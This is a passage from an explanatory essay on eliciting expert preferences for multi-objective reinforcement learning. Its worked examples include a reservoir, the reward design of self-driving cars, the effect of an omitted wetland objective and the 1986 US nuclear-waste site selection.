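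The tests used two simulated control tasks with two objectives each. The interactive method found good policies faster than its non-interactive counterpart when the user's preferences strongly favoured one objective, but it sometimes got stuck. This could happen in a reservoir example. Suppose the first policies are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6), and an expert with a weight of 0.3 on energy prefers (0.3, 0.6). The program sets the limits at about 0.25 and 0.52. This expert's best policy is C, but its energy score of 0.2 is below the limit, so the search moves away from C and towards B. The expert loses 0.09 despite answering every question correctly.

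These tests simulated users with formulas that always chose the option with the highest weighted sum. The formulas didn't model fatigue or changes of mind, so the tests measure the speed of the search but not whether a person would find the process easier.

### When preferences change after deployment

An elicited utility function describes what the expert wanted on the day of the interview. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build and governments with different priorities take office in that time. They recommend preparing a set of policies so that the system can switch to another when preferences change, instead of performing poorly while it learns a new one.

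Suppose a drought lowers the reservoir operator's weight on energy from 0.5 to 0.3. An operator with the whole coverage set can replace B with C immediately, while one with only B loses 0.09 a year until the engineer computes a new policy. The advantage of having the set therefore depends on how long it takes to optimise again, which might be minutes with a small, known model or weeks with a large simulator.

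Switching policies can also mean paying penalties for cancelled equipment orders and taking time to retrain staff. If the reservoir operator abandons A in May, the turbines may already have used the water that C would have stored. C's value vector applies to a year that begins with C, so the engineer has to recalculate the results from the current water level.

If a new turbine or a drier climate changes what each policy achieves, the old coverage set is out of date, but the elicited utility function is still usable. The coverage set is more durable when preferences change instead.

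### Which to do first

The best order depends mainly on the following conditions:

| Condition | Elicit first | Compute a set first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objectives | Five or more | Two or three |
| Who decides | One accountable person | Several parties who need to agree on a policy |
| Cost of each optimisation | High | Low |
| More likely to change | The environment | Preferences |
| Before the system is used | Nobody can choose a policy | Somebody has time to compare policies |

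When these conditions conflict, as they often will, the analyst can ask a few questions, compute a coverage set for the weights that remain possible, and show it to the expert. *Preference Programming* examines decision models that include both the effort of asking further questions and the loss from a non-optimal choice. Suppose a single answer shows that the reservoir expert's weight on energy is below 0.5, which leaves B and C. If all the remaining weights are equally likely, choosing C immediately loses only 0.004 in utility on average compared with knowing the exact weight, and at most 0.05. Another hour of questions would hardly be worthwhile, but the analyst can show the expert B and C side by side in a minute.

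## Does elicitation take the decision away from the engineer?

An engineer who shows the expert policies B and C leaves the last choice to the expert. Hayes and colleagues think this is where the choice belongs. They object that a hand-written reward puts "decision power where it does not belong", because the engineer who writes it has to guess both what the real decision makers want and how the system will respond. The case for elicitation as a remedy rests on four premises:

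1. A hand-written reward fixes the trade-offs between objectives, even if the engineer never thinks about them.
2. Engineers have neither the authority to fix these trade-offs nor the knowledge to predict what a given reward will do.
3. Elicitation takes the trade-offs from the expert instead.
4. The optimiser then adds no value judgement.

Hayes and colleagues argue for the first two. Elicitation takes the decision away from the engineer only if the other two are also true.

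### How engineers set rewards

Research on self-driving cars provides the most detailed evidence. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), reviewed 19 publications that trained cars by reinforcement learning. For eight of these, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the objectives by trial and error until they liked the car's behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in this field.

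The practice is common elsewhere too. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024) describe hand-adjusted weighted sums as a common technique for planning robots' movements. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

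Nobody has to state a trade-off in this process, but the finished reward contains one. Knox and colleagues recover it by running the standard gamble backwards. Suppose a reward gives a car 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. If p is the probability of arriving, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. A car that maximises this reward should set off even if it would crash on almost two trips in three.

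Nine of the published rewards allowed this kind of calculation. Seven gave a higher score for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so no risk of a crash could justify staying parked. The other two limited the risk, but even the stricter limit allowed a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

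The researchers who wrote these rewards presumably don't think a crash is better than a parked car. They may have kept the penalty low to help the program learn. With a high penalty, the best policy for a program that still drives badly may be never to move, and a program that learns this policy gets no practice. The penalty therefore serves two purposes, and a reader can't tell how much of it reflects the harm of a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a lower one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

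Booth and colleagues tested whether people can write a reward even for a goal they fully understand. They gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

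For 53% of participants, the final reward did not encode the task, because in at least one layout of the grid the policy that maximised the reward did worse than the best policy for the task. Most participants had rated each combination of hunger and thirst by how good it seemed at that moment, without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the policy that maximised that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Many participants had also tailored their reward to one algorithm. Of 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

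Most participants were students, and a professional team would have more than an hour, but also a harder problem than a grid with four numbers. Everybody knew the goal, so the failures had nothing to do with values. They are evidence that engineers can't reliably predict what a reward will do, but not that a water manager would write better rewards. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that non-experts also judge one moment at a time. Elicitation avoids this problem because the expert judges the results of a whole run and the optimiser does the rest of the calculation.

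The research on clutches shows how well a trade-off can be hidden. Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, wanted a clutch for heavy machinery to engage quickly but without a jolt that would disturb the operator. Their program maximised

γᵗ · c/(v + c)

where t is the time until the clutch engages, v is the speed of the piston at that moment, and c is 0.001. A slower piston means a smaller jolt. The discount factor γ sets the trade-off, and after preliminary tests with higher values the researchers chose 0.5. With that value, slowing the piston from 0.001 to almost zero is worth one extra unit of time. With a γ of 0.9, it would be worth 6.6 units. An operator could have answered a question about this exchange, but would hardly have recognised it in a discount factor.

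The group's later work changed the reward. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (2012), in *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*, trained a control signal in simulation and then improved it on a real clutch, using a different reward based on the measured loss of torque. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, compared several ways of combining the objectives and mapped the trade-offs each could reach. Hayes and colleagues cite this comparison as finding better policies than the original reward did. But engineers carried out both studies, so the comparison doesn't show that an expert's weights would have been better than theirs.

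No experiment can establish the claim about authority. Hayes and colleagues limit it to decisions of significant importance, and a manufacturer may reasonably let its engineers decide how smoothly a clutch should engage. The claim is more convincing for a reservoir, where the engineer would be choosing between farmers and electricity customers without a mandate from either group.

Keeping the objectives separate does not by itself take the decision away from the engineer. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, criticise arbitrary rewards and ask whether a car that hits street furniture should lose 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points. They recommend a separate utility function, but repeatedly describe the preferences in it as those of the system designer or the user.

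### What the engineer still decides

The third premise is true of the weights, which come from the expert's answers. But the engineer, or an analyst working with the engineer, makes several other choices that can change the recommended policy:

| Choice | Effect in the reservoir examples |
|---|---|
| Objectives | The expert cannot give weight to an objective that no question mentions. |
| Scales | Redrawing the irrigation scale without correcting the weights moved C from last place to first. |
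| Form of the function | Using a weighted sum instead of the multiplicative form selected A instead of B. |
| Type of question | Questions that involved a certain outcome inflated the constants and put A ahead of B. |
| Noise model | Treating every answer as exact let one mistake rule out the true weight. |
| ESR or SER | ESR selected the steady policy E, and SER selected D, which never has a balanced year. |
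| Rule for combining experts | Averaging weights of 0.2 and 0.8 selected B, which was neither expert's first choice. |

In the 2026 heart study, the researchers chose the linear form, the query algorithm and the rule for averaging.

Even measuring an objective can require a value judgement. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a car's progress as the share of the route it has covered. One car always stops halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, so they score the same on this objective whatever its weight. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car for their own commutes. A passenger could have told the engineer this, but only if asked how to measure progress, and an interview about weights would not include that question.

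The fourth premise is true in a narrow sense, since maximising a given function within a given model adds nothing to the function. But the model contains a discount factor, and Booth and colleagues note that developers typically choose it to give the algorithm a workable time horizon. Suppose one way of running the dam has a utility of 0.65 a year for 20 years, after which silt has filled part of the lake and the utility drops to 0.40. Another way flushes out the silt and has a utility of 0.60 every year. The first is better if

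0.05 × (1 − γ²⁰) > 0.20 × γ²⁰

which is true for any γ below about 0.92. An engineer who sets γ at 0.90 to speed up the computation lets the lake fill with silt, and one who sets it at 0.95 does not. The expert's answers about single years don't say which is right.

### An objective that nobody lists

Leaving out an objective can do more damage than getting a weight wrong. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward includes progress but not the passengers' experience. The car may accelerate and brake harshly, because comfort has no effect on its score.

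Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine optimises a function that includes only some of them. They identified the conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's true utility arbitrarily low.

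A wetland below the dam can illustrate this. Suppose that energy, irrigation and the wetland each need their own share of the water, and that true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three shares. Nobody mentioned the wetland during the interview, so the elicited function contains only the first two terms. The table shows what happens as the optimiser takes water from the wetland and divides it equally between energy and irrigation:

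| Wetland's share of the water | Elicited utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | −2.20 | −3.30 |
| 10% | −1.60 | −3.90 |
| 1% | −1.41 | −6.01 |
| 0.01% | −1.39 | −10.60 |

Every step raises the elicited utility. The last one raises it by only 0.02 and lowers the true utility by 4.6. More questions about energy and irrigation would not help, because the wetland loses its water whatever weights those two objectives have.

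How much is lost depends on the form of the true utility function. With square roots instead of logarithms, drying out the wetland completely would lower true utility only from 1.73 to 1.41. An engineer who doesn't know that the wetland matters can't know which case applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the function as the results come in. If the optimiser had stopped when the wetland was down to 10%, somebody might have noticed that it was drying out.

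*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward an engineer wrote as evidence about the true objective in the setting the engineer had in mind, and has the agent plan cautiously in other settings. The same caution would also make sense for an elicited utility function when the optimiser's results are far outside anything the expert considered.

### Combining several experts

If the engineer questions more than one expert, somebody has to combine the answers. The result of averaging the weights can depend on how the engineer drew the scales, even though averaging seems neutral. Suppose one reservoir expert gives energy a weight of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8. The average is 0.55, which selects A.

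Now suppose the engineer extends the energy scale from 500 to 1,000 gigawatt-hours to leave room for a new turbine. All the energy scores halve, so each expert has to count energy twice as heavily against irrigation to express the same preferences. The first expert's weights go from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.7, and the second's from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1.6 and 0.2. Dividing each pair by its total gives:

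| Top of the energy scale | First expert's weight on energy | Second expert's weight on energy | Average | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 gigawatt-hours | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| 1,000 gigawatt-hours | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.68 | B |

The first expert still prefers C and the second still prefers A. But to make the weights sum to 1, the engineer divided the first expert's weights by 1.3 and the second's by 1.8, which reduced the second expert's influence on the average. This happened even though the engineer corrected every weight properly, unlike in the earlier mistake of redrawing a scale without correcting the weights. Scaling everybody's weights to the same length, as the heart study did, leaves the same problem.

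Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a single utility function for all parties may represent only the average preferences and neglect minorities. They describe two alternatives. The generalised Gini function sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives more weight to the lower ones. Nash social welfare multiplies the utilities together and takes a root, which doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect it either, so the top of the energy scale no longer matters. The table applies these rules to the same two experts on the original scale:

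| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | **0.630** | 0.623 | 0.538 |
| Gini, with 0.7 on the lower utility and 0.3 on the higher | 0.570 | **0.618** | 0.463 |
| Product of utilities | 0.374 | **0.387** | 0.254 |
| Product, if the energy scale starts at 0.2 instead of 0 | **0.260** | 0.259 | 0.126 |

The last row shows that the product still depends on where the scale starts. An engineer might well start the energy scale at 0.2, because none of the three policies produces less, and this would change the result from B to A. Applying the Gini rule also requires a way to tell which expert is worse off, and the experts' preferences don't provide one. Choosing among these rules means deciding how much protection a dissatisfied minority should get, which is as much a value judgement as setting any of the weights.

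### Whose preferences to use

Calling someone an expert can blur the difference between knowing what a policy will do and having the right to decide whether it is worth doing. A hydrologist can say how much irrigation results from policy A, but has no special claim to decide how much the farmers should give up. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and expect the right balance between their interests to vary by region.

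Sometimes a public body has already set a trade-off. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million when assessing its projects. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of a car's objectives in money, using such figures where they exist. The engineer would then set fewer trade-offs, although the choice of money as the common unit is itself contentious.

The affected people can also build the function themselves. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a food charity in Pittsburgh, whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should distribute the food. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings by giving a recipient more points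 the higher it ranks. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues report that the process improved perceived fairness and the distribution of food.

This gives affected people much more say than an interview with one expert. But somebody still had to choose the voting rule and how much each group's votes should count. The models also rank individual recipients, so they can mix values with guesses about consequences, as choices between transplant patients do.

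### The nuclear-waste sites of 1986

The US search for a nuclear-waste repository tested how much an elicited utility function can influence a controversial public decision. The Department of Energy had nominated five sites and had to recommend three to the president for detailed study, which would require exploratory shafts and could cost as much as $1 billion per site. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) evaluated the five sites in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* to help the department choose.

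DOE first used three simple methods to combine its rankings of the sites, and it undertook the formal analysis after receiving many comments on those methods. Five of its own managers supplied the utility functions. Specialists from DOE and its contractors designed the scales for harder-to-measure effects, such as damage to scenery.

In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle later repeated the interviews, this time with 15 students at an environmental college in Washington State. They kept the department's ratings of the sites and changed mainly the people who answered. The table shows the utilities from both groups, out of 100. "Before closure" covers building and operating the repository and transporting waste to it, and "after closure" covers the period once it is sealed.

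| Site | Managers, before closure | Managers, after closure | Students, before closure | Students, after closure | Recommended in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 75.2 | 99.98 | 68.0 | 84.0 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 70.1 | 99.99 | 71.3 | 85.0 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 66.9 | 99.98 | 70.3 | 84.1 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 61.3 | 99.99 | 55.8 | 86.2 | No |
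| Hanford, Washington | 48.5 | 99.76 | 57.7 | 82.2 | Yes |

The Secretary of Energy announced the three sites on 28 May 1986, as Exchange Monitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported. One was Hanford, which ranked last both before and after closure under the managers' own utilities, and so ranked last under any weighting of the two periods. Yucca Mountain, Richton and Deaf Smith were the top three unless the period after closure received more than about 99.8% of the weight.

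DOE had a respectable reason to depart from the ranking. It had warned that the three best sites are not necessarily the best combination of three, and its guidelines called for a variety of rock types. Yucca Mountain is volcanic tuff, Hanford is basalt and the other three sites are salt. If the department had chosen three salt sites and salt had proved unsuitable, it would have had to start again. A utility function that scores one site at a time cannot represent the advantage of variety. But variety explains only the choice of Hanford. The department also recommended Deaf Smith over Richton, although both are salt sites and Richton scored higher in both periods.

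The students ranked Richton first for the period before closure, followed by Deaf Smith and Yucca Mountain. Construction cost had largely determined the managers' ranking, but some students could not imagine a cost that would be too high. Weiner and Quiggle conclude that the results depend strongly on who answers, and that the public or stakeholders should supply the utility functions when a decision is supposed to include public input.

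Their numbers also show that this dependence is limited. The same three sites ranked highest before closure with both groups, and each of the three beat Hanford in both periods. Replacing the managers with these students would have changed the favourite without making Hanford any easier to justify. Fifteen environmental students do not represent the public either. Weiner and Quiggle also say that relying on the department's site ratings was probably the greatest flaw in their study. When they asked professors to design new scales for damage to scenery and historic places, the results were entirely different from the department's. The people who prepare the questions therefore still have a lot of influence, even when different people answer them.

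DOE's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization* (1986) cautioned that no formal analysis can account for every important factor in such a complex decision. In 1987 Congress restricted the search to Yucca Mountain. According to Weiner and Quiggle, no methodical analysis supported that decision, and political feasibility was apparently the only consideration.

### Choices that others can check

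The best defence of elicitation is that, although the engineer keeps many choices, other people can examine them one at a time. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has knocked over a vase. If the robot has a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. If it keeps the objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner may reply that the robot has overestimated the risk to the dog, which would be an error in the model, or that a small risk of a harmless bump is better than a broken vase, which is a disagreement with the utility function. These errors require different corrections, and a single score does not show which one occurred.

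Outsiders can criticise a tuned reward too, as the crash calculations for self-driving cars show. But of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. For the others, they had to write to the authors. Even with the complete formula, they could not tell whether the designers had set a low crash penalty because of their view of crashes or to help the program learn.

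The nuclear-waste analysis was much easier to examine piece by piece. Weiner and Quiggle could replace the managers' preferences while keeping the site ratings, and anybody could see that the department had recommended the site its own analysis ranked last. The department could still depart from the ranking, but its reasons for doing so had to come from outside the analysis.

For this kind of scrutiny, the reservoir's farmers would need the utility function and its weights. They would also need to know that the engineer considered a multiplicative function, that using it would have meant choosing B instead of A, and which of the expert's answers supported the simpler form. They could then ask the engineer to put that question to the expert again, or to a farmer.
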